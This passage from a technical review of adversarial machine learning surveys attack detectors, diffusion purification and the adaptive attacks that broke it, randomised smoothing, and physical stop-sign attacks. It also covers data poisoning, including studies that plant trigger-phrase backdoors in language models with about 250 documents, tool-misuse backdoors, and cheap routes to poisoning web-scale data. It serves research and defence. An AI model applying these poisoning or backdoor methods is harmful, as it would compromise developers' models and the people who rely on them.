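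*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) identifies the same limit in a system that checks radio messages from other vehicles against a car's own sensors. The check works only if the attacker can't falsify both. The paper suggests hardware that can verify that nobody has tampered with a sensor's output, or additional sensors that an attacker would have to deceive by different means.

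## Can a network screen, clean or think longer about a suspect input?

The odd-one-out check for vehicle sensors acts on each input as it arrives. A system with a single camera can't compare sources, but it can still inspect a picture, alter it or use more computation on it before answering. Some of these defences work with an existing classifier, which would avoid the need for adversarial training.

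### Flagging suspect inputs

A detector is a model that predicts whether someone has altered an input. It can be a separate network or the classifier itself with an extra class called "adversarial".

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested the extra class on 6.3 million records of network traffic, about 18% of them malicious. Alatawi trained 15 models to recognise malicious traffic, then altered malicious records so that the models would label them normal. Six of the eight attacks use gradients:

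- the fast gradient sign method
- PGD
- two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack
- DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest route to another class
- JSMA, which changes only the most influential measurements

The other two, ZOO and HopSkipJump, work from a model's outputs.

On average, 56% of the altered records passed as normal before retraining, although the paper's abstract gives this figure as 41%. When Alatawi retrained the models with altered records as a third class, the average fell to 25%. The best detector in the study was an ensemble of decision trees rather than a deep network. Trained the same way, it let through only 3%.

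The averages hide large differences between attacks. After retraining, PGD succeeded 5% of the time, but ZOO succeeded 44% and one version of Carlini–Wagner 39%. The models were also trained and tested on the same eight attack types. A further classifier identified the attack behind an altered record with 97% accuracy, which suggests that each method leaves a recognisable pattern. The detectors may have learned those patterns, and a new method might leave a different one.

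All the altered records came from attacks on one small neural network, which Alatawi then tried on the other models. No attack targeted the detectors themselves. A detector turns an input into a score, just as a classifier does, so an attacker who knows both can search for a change δ that makes

classifier's loss − c × detector's "adversarial" score

as large as possible, where c sets how much weight the detector gets.

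A detector can greatly restrict an attacker without stopping the attack, as the linear classifier from earlier shows. That classifier gave a dog picture a score of −0.5, and a budget of 8/255 let the attacker raise the score by up to 0.96. Suppose a linear detector has weights of the same size, and at half of the pixel values the same change works against both models. Changing only those values raises the classifier's score by 0.48 and lowers the detector's "adversarial" score by the same amount. If the attacker also changes a fifth of the remaining values to raise the classifier's score further, the picture scores +0.08 and is classified as a cat. These extra changes raise the detector's score slightly, but it is still 0.39 lower than it was for the unaltered dog.

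### Cleaning a picture with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before the classifier receives the picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, which has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the incoming picture x, giving √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise.
2. Use a diffusion model to remove the noise gradually, until a clean-looking picture remains.
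3. Classify that picture with an ordinary network.

In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, α is about 0.9, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where brightness runs from −1 to 1. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel by at most 0.063 on this scale, so the noise hides the change at any single pixel. But the attacker's changes add up across pixels while the noise mostly cancels, and in the linear classifier the attack would still move the score about ten times as far as the noise does. The defence therefore depends largely on whether the diffusion model rebuilds the picture without the attacker's pattern.

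Adding more noise removes more of the attack, but it also removes more of the object in the picture. When Nie and colleagues raised the noise level by a third, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 91.0% to 89.0%.

At the higher level, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy at 8/255 for DiffPure, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. DiffPure also seemed to cope with more kinds of attack. It kept 55% accuracy against an attack that slightly bends the picture, while a network adversarially trained on per-pixel changes kept 4.8%. Nie and colleagues considered the method too slow for real-time use.

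### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

Attacking DiffPure directly requires calculating a gradient through every denoising step, and storing all those steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues instead reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that this gave the attack poor directions. They approximated the process with fewer, larger steps and calculated the gradient directly, which lowered accuracy under PGD from 74.4% to 46.8%. *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) reported similar figures with their own attacks.

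Repeated attempts were another problem, because DiffPure draws new noise each time and may classify the same picture correctly once and wrongly the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each picture once understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit it. If an altered picture fools the system on 20% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

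In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected further errors in how earlier tests calculated gradients. They then purified each attacked picture ten times and scored the results in two ways.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, original test | 70.6% |
| *DiffAttack* | 46.9% |
| Lee and Kim, direct gradients | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, full gradients and more averaging over noise | 45.8% |
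| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten must be correct | 17.2% |

The tests used classifiers of two sizes and often only a few hundred pictures, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The fall from about 70% to below 50% is much larger than that.

Kassis and colleagues also dropped the per-pixel limit and instead capped a measure of how different two pictures look to people. Their attack made smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the added noise is less likely to drown out. Accuracy fell to about 3%, even with a vote over 128 purified copies. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier gave an accuracy of only 0.8%. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under this kind of attack, and proposes a new one that did better in the paper's own tests.

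Newer purifiers need the same scrutiny. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input picture only as a guide. The MimicDiffusion paper reported about 92% robust accuracy, but according to Kassis and colleagues, the test left out the gradient through that guide. With the gradient restored, a majority vote classified only 26% to 28% of attacked pictures correctly.

Kassis and colleagues argue that purification fails because the purifier is itself a neural network. An attacker can look for an input that the purifier turns into a picture of the wrong class, and the classifier then labels that picture correctly.

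Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked pictures further from the originals, raising the average straight-line distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of that movement came from the purifier's own random noise, which also made the attacks less effective. When Liu and Wei used the same noise for the attack and the test, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%.

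With the noise fixed, purification shrank the region around a picture to about a quarter of its radius, so small changes to the picture were much smaller when they reached the classifier. This gives some protection, since an undefended network would classify almost nothing correctly. The 23.7% figure applies when the attacker knows the noise in advance, which is usually unrealistic. It is useful for judging how much protection remains when the defence can't rely on chance, but it doesn't predict well how a single attack on a deployed system would turn out.

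Testing purifiers properly also takes a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack on one purifier in which each A100, a data-centre AI chip, processed only 16 pictures a day. At that rate, 10,000 test pictures would occupy one chip for 625 days. For text, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken the two main diffusion purifiers. Given what happened to DiffPure, this is better evidence of a lack of testing than of security.

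### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof. The system classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the picture to change that label. If the leading label has a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up has p_B, the answer can't change within a straight-line distance of

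R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network labels 80% of the noisy copies "dog" and 10% "cat". Since Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28,

R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53.

The formula describes the worst case, where the boundaries between classes are flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length 0.53 shifts all the noisy copies by 1.06 standard deviations. The share of "dog" then falls to 41% and the share of "cat" rises to meet it. With any other arrangement of the classes, the same change leaves "dog" level with "cat" or ahead of it.

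The proof depends only on the two shares, whatever network produced them. A developer can therefore use a diffusion model to denoise each copy before classification, and the guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together, even if an attacker knows both in full. Liu and Wei cite work by Carlini and colleagues that obtained meaningful guarantees this way. DiffPure's robust accuracy had no such proof, so a better attack could lower it.

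However, the guaranteed distances are small. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes shorter than 0.5. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture equally, that distance allows only a third of a brightness step per value. In the CIFAR-10 example, 0.53 allows about 2.4 steps, well short of the usual limit of 8. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of the method for other kinds of change and several negative results about it.

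Adding noise increases the guaranteed distance only if the network can still recognise the picture. Suppose doubling σ to 1 cuts the share of "dog" from 80% to 60% and raises "cat" from 10% to 20%. The distance hardly changes, at 0.55, and the network will probably mislabel more pictures.

The vote also takes a lot of computation, because the system can only estimate the shares by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 93.3%. With σ at 0.5, this guarantees a distance of 0.75. With 10,000 unanimous copies the distance is 1.60, so a hundred times the computation roughly doubles it. Kassis and colleagues consider this too much computation for most practical systems.

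A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the size of the region around the altered picture that is certified for the wrong label. An attacker who can change a picture by more than the guaranteed distance may therefore produce a certified error.

### Longer reasoning

Smoothing runs the network on its noisy copies in parallel, while some newer models use extra computation in sequence, by writing out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning helped language models resist many text attacks. It helped much less with attacked images, where the attacks' success rate fell from 46% at the start to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

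McDonald and colleagues proposed an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, under which extra computation helps more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked data. If so, adversarial training should make later reasoning more useful.

The experiment used three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The first had no adversarial training. The second had light adversarial training, at 2/255, in its image encoder, the part that turns pictures into features. The third had adversarial training throughout, at 8/255.

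In one test, a white-box PGD attack altered a picture of a football so that the model would describe the ball's shape as "cube". As a defence, the prompt included a reminder to trust a written description, "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", over the picture. McDonald and colleagues added computation by repeating the description up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed, across questions about the shape, colour and texture of objects in four pictures.

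| Adversarial training | No reminder, 64/255 | One description, 64/255 | Five descriptions, 64/255 | No reminder, 16/255 | Five descriptions, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Throughout | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 | over 100 | over 100 |

With the reminder, the attack took much longer to succeed against the most robust model but hardly any longer against the ordinary one. The lightly trained model benefited mainly at the smaller budget, which was closer to the changes it was trained on. These results fit the hypothesis. But the reminder more or less gave the model the answer, so the test shows whether a model can follow a helpful instruction under attack, not whether it can work out the truth. An attacker could also overcome the reminder by searching about two and a half times as long, though successful attacks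 on the most robust model had to make the ball look more like a cube.

A black-box test used actual reasoning on 200 pictures, which others had altered by up to 16/255 in attacks on different models. Each question had 30 possible answers.

| Adversarial training | Attacked pictures, direct answer | Attacked pictures, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
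| Throughout | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues found the improvement statistically significant only for the two adversarially trained models. But the gains were 13, 19 and 22 pictures, too close together to show alone that adversarial training made reasoning more useful. Tests on other models give that idea some support. Two ordinary models with 72 billion and 90 billion parameters gained only 10 pictures and 1 picture on a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible answers, so their size didn't make up for the lack of robust training. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model improved significantly with thousands of words of reasoning only after its image encoder had been adversarially trained.

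One picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, suggests that this is because later reasoning can do little if the encoder has already lost or distorted the evidence. The snout came up 28 times in the reasoning of the robust version of that reasoning model. It came up four times in the ordinary version's reasoning, which described it as absent and led to the wrong answer.

Siddiqui and Breuel similarly found that adversarially training only a network's late layers did little, because the weakness began in the early ones. Reasoning also adds sequential steps, as extra layers do. A 30-layer model that writes 500 tokens (words or parts of words) runs 15,000 layers in sequence, although it reuses the same weights and gains no capacity. Repeating a description in the prompt adds few sequential steps, because the model processes the copies largely in parallel. The football test is therefore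 evidence about extra computation but not about depth.

### Neither adversarial training nor purification

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tried to build the extra steps into the network. Its units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit has a direction, which its neighbours pull towards their own. They do this over three update steps in each of three blocks, and are meant to correct a unit that an attack has pushed off course. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another.

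The network classified 86.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy was 76.6% against changes of up to 8/255, measured with the version of AutoAttack for models with random steps, which averaged gradients over 20 random starts. The leading CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench scores slightly lower, at 75.3%, but that ranking excludes models of this kind. On CIFAR-100 the network's robust accuracy was 50.4%. It was not tested on ImageNet.

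Increasing the number of updates per block from three to five lowered clean accuracy to 65.4% and robust accuracy to 54.1%. Giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.1% but lowered robust accuracy to 0.03%.

Pictures altered to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the new network's accuracy to 70.6%, 6 points lower than the white-box attack did. The white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much, so it missed errors, possibly because of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. Their comparison lists DiffPure at 71.3%, its original result with a larger classifier, but later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy to between 17% and 46%.

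## Can an attacker use the training data instead?

Researchers tested the defences above assuming that nobody had tampered with the training data. Collecting varied data makes that assumption less safe. A developer who wants pictures of every kind of street, weather and camera has to gather them from many sources, some of which accept material from anyone. An attacker who contributes to one of these open sources can poison the training data without access to the model.

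### General damage and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate in general. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, which makes the model commit an error the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of an image. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so measuring its accuracy on clean inputs is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

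Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two attacks using 8,000 images of handwritten digits. To cause general damage, they gave some images random wrong labels. To create a backdoor, they put a small white square on some images and labelled those images "0". The table shows the results when they poisoned 20% of the data. The last column shows the share of other digits that the model read as 0 when they carried the square.

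| Model | Accuracy, no poisoning | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

The random forest was least affected by wrong labels, but its backdoor worked every time. None of these models is a deep network. Few attackers could control 20% of a large training set, but the backdoors were almost as reliable with control of only 5%.

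### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

More clean data does help against general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupted. They then measured perplexity on clean text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. The relative increase was roughly

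C × s^a,

where s is the poisoned share of the text. The values of C and a changed with model size and over the course of training. Because the damage depends on the share, adding clean text reduces it.

Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose the chance that an example has size t or more falls as 1/t³. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth then reduces the damage about fourfold if the amount of data stays in proportion to the size of the model, and about 21-fold if data is plentiful.

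Backdoors seem to depend on the number of poisoned examples instead. The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

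Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. They compared the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

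In most of these comparisons, the larger models were also trained on more data, so they might have been easier to poison, which would hide a benefit from dilution. But the smaller models gave similar results when trained on half or twice the usual amount of text, so dilution alone seems to have little effect over that range. Two further tests support this. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger switched the output from English to German. When the team fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack.

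These results cover only text models of at most 13 billion parameters and a few narrow behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The figure of 250 is also specific to that attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model misuse software tools when triggered. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Clean examples did stop the model from misbehaving without the trigger, which helps the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden.

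### Does a larger or more flexible network resist?

The evidence on model size is mixed. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 language models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent link between size and vulnerability. With ten poisoned examples, 1% of the fine-tuning data, attacks had an average success rate of 38.8%. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoning affected a 27-billion-parameter model more widely than the 4-billion and 12-billion versions.

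A larger model kept less of the effect of poisoning in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers poisoned small language models to prefer one company over a competitor, then trained them on clean examples to follow instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. These studies used different attacks at different stages of training, and none of them varied depth on its own.

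There is a theoretical reason to expect flexible networks to be easier to backdoor than linear models. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, consider an attacker who adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and changes the labels of those examples. Training gives a linear classifier a weight on the trigger proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a new input then moves the score by about

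πα × α = πα².

A network that learns its own features can form a detector whose output grows with the square of the trigger's strength. Training gives this detector a weight proportional to πα², so the trigger moves the score by about

πα² × α² = πα⁴.

An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong to have the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong for the feature-learning network. Seddik and Seddik tested this on synthetic data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s. With 1% of one class poisoned, a trigger of strength 1 succeeded 97% of the time against the feature-learning network and 15% of the time against the linear classifier. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed for either model.

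The exact theory covers a single unit, so it doesn't show what extra layers would do, although experiments with a full network showed a similar gap. Seddik and Seddik also offer the theory as an explanation for the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found. It can be only a partial explanation, because if the strength of the trigger stays the same, poisoned examples must still make up a fixed share of the training data under the formula. Doubling the clean data would therefore double the number of poisoned examples needed.

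### Pictures and sensors

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could realistically tamper with image training data. It studied datasets that list web addresses and captions but don't contain the pictures. When a domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and change the pictures that later users of the dataset download. At the prices of the time, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures, for $60.

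Far fewer pictures could be enough. In a private simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time, without a trigger. The attacker in this scenario can't change the captions, so only pictures with suitable captions are useful. They also searched two collections for signs of such an attack and found none.

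Later work on CLIP also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. When *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) enlarged the collection but kept the poisoned share fixed, attacks became more successful until they levelled off. The noisier of two collections needed more poisoned examples to reach this plateau, but 35 per target picture were enough. For models that answer questions about pictures, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers which worked poorly with 1% poisoned data all became reliable at about 5%.

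Combining sensors stops some backdoors. *BadFusion* (2024) found that ordinary image backdoors failed against detectors that use both a camera and LiDAR, because only scattered and inconsistent parts of the trigger survived the fusion step. But a backdoor designed for that step could make objects disappear or change their apparent size.

An attacker may not need to change any labels. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) added a small cluster of points to some of the cars in LiDAR training data and kept the label "car". The detector learned to associate the cluster with cars. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it misclassified 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists that carried the cluster. Parsons and Li added the points by computer and have not yet shown that a real object on the road would have the same effect.

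Robots that learn from demonstrations face a similar risk. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports backdoors planted in robot-control models by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations.

### Partition and vote

One defence has a proof that holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each, and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's contents. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

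Suppose 240 networks vote on a picture of a traffic sign, with 150 votes for "stop" and 90 for "speed limit". If 29 votes switch from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still wins by 121 to 119. If 30 switch, the vote is tied at 120 each, and the tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed list. The answer therefore withstands 30 switched votes if "stop" comes before "speed limit" in the list, and 29 otherwise.

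The attacker therefore has to add or remove at least 30 or 31 training examples to change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong in a different part. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which every poisoned example reaches a different network and controls its vote.

The guarantee from voting on separate parts of the data also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger must not fool the system when the training data is clean. A trigger that does is an adversarial input, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

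The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each network learns from a small fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of training examples an attacker could add or remove with half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Data | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
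| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 50 networks, each trained on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the vote was right 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, which had a different design, were right 93% to 95% of the time. Using more networks raises the largest possible guarantee, but on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs it made each network so inaccurate that the typical guarantee shrank.

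Even a unanimous vote can withstand changes to at most half of the networks. A guarantee against 250 poisoned examples, the number used in the language-model study, would therefore need at least 500 networks, each trained on about 1/500 of the data.

The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because every network can then learn from all the images without labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the networks. With 1,000 networks, this version classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and typically withstood 392 changed labels. Its guarantee does not cover altered images, such as those used in backdoors, or an attack like Mirage.

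*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each example to train several networks. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each network learns as efficiently as possible from its share of the data.

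### The price of checking sources

Developers can also try to keep poisoned examples out. To protect image collections, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) for every picture. Anyone who downloads the collection can then discard pictures that no longer match their hashes. Six of the collections they studied have adopted this.

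The check also removes many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, which changes the hash. A looser comparison would keep more harmless pictures, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to pass it. Even an exact match shows only that a picture hasn't changed since the collection was made, and it may have been poisoned before then.

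Filtering reduces the amount of poisoned text without being good at recognising it. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text planted in public comments would end up in a language model's training data. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives

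0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The filters also rejected most pages with ordinary comments, letting 7.2% through. Having a language model rewrite the text removed gibberish and similar crude attacks, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

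Reviewing labels can expose a simple backdoor that relies on wrong labels, but not Mirage, where the labels are correct. Using fewer, better-known sources would give attackers fewer opportunities to tamper with the data, but could leave gaps in coverage, like DINOv2's relative weakness on artworks.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This rule would favour common pictures over rare ones, but rare pictures are much of the reason for having a varied collection.

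## How much of the threat survives outside the laboratory?

An attacker who poisons a data set or uploads an altered picture only has to change digital files, but fooling a car's camera usually means changing something on the road that the camera will then photograph. Researchers have argued since 2017 about how well this works. The question matters when judging a defence, because resisting changes that nobody can make in practice doesn't make a system safer.

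### The stop-sign dispute

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers, arranged to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. They had full access to the classifier, which labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

They also listed the conditions such an attack has to work under. The camera's distance and angle change as the car approaches, and the light and weather vary. The attacker can't control the background. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a very faint pattern. Physical attacks therefore tend to use visible patterns, so robust accuracy at 8/255 is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be against them.

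The same summer, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported a more reassuring result. Printed stop signs altered with three existing methods fooled a detector only from particular distances and angles.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied to the sticker study in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that study's pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

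The explanation was the difference between a classifier and a detector. The classifier had received a small, close crop of the sign, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and the box it draws rarely fits exactly, so the pattern can reach the labelling stage shifted or at a different size. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical sign that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

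Within two months, three of the same researchers had fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Tiny changes were enough to fool them on a single image, but a pattern that worked throughout a video had to be large and obvious. The researchers printed three such patterns and stuck them on a real stop sign. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which was more extreme, fooled it more often, although poor contrast with the trees behind the sign may have helped.

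Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) had more success in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their main target, YOLO v2, scores 1,805 possible boxes in every image, so to hide a sign, an attack must keep the "stop sign" score low in all of them. The table shows how often the detectors missed the altered signs.

| Detector and attack | Frames missed, laboratory | Frames missed, outdoors |
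|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, full-sign poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster made for YOLO v2 | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Physical signs could fool detectors, but less reliably outdoors, especially when the attacker had designed the attack for a different detector. The attacks worked at distances of up to 30 feet, which a car at 30 mph covers in about 0.7 seconds. To stop a car from reacting in time, the pattern would also have to work from much farther away. Eykholt and colleagues left tests with moving vehicles to future work.

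Some later tests were even further from road conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested its attack on traffic signs printed on A4 paper, and its sample photographs were taken from half a metre away.

### From missed frames to missed signs

A car doesn't need to recognise a sign in every frame, so hiding the sign in some frames may not be enough. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks designed to hide signs from recognition systems. They used four car models from leading US brands and had no access to the cars' software. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack they tried, only two worked, though both worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

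One likely reason for the low overall rate is that the cars remember signs. Once the system detects a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If an attack works 85% of the time and the car has 30 independent chances, the attacker's chance of hiding the sign throughout is

0.85³⁰ ≈ 0.8%.

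Real frames are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time once this memory was taken into account, even when the attacker had white-box access.

Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one detection is enough. With the same 30 chances, an attack that works 15% of the time has an over 99% probability of succeeding at least once. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate for false signs on commercial systems in production cars. Success meant the sign appeared on the car's display, which doesn't show that the car would have braked.

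A recognition error also has to get through the rest of the driving system before it affects how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined three object-hiding attacks alongside tracking, planning and control. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the 2023 study showed that attacks that hide an object more than 70% of the time can still have no effect on the driving. The 2023 study also proposed an attack designed for the whole system, so the failure of older attacks doesn't show that these systems are safe. The 2026 paper cites other work in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

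*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that a vandal could more simply cover a stop sign with a bag or knock it over. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind. Making a detector resist tiny changes may therefore not be worthwhile if it then misses more unaltered signs.

### RAND's case for optimism

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) similarly concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. In their scenario, an enemy tries to hide a valuable asset from a system that combines aerial cameras, radar images and intercepted communications.

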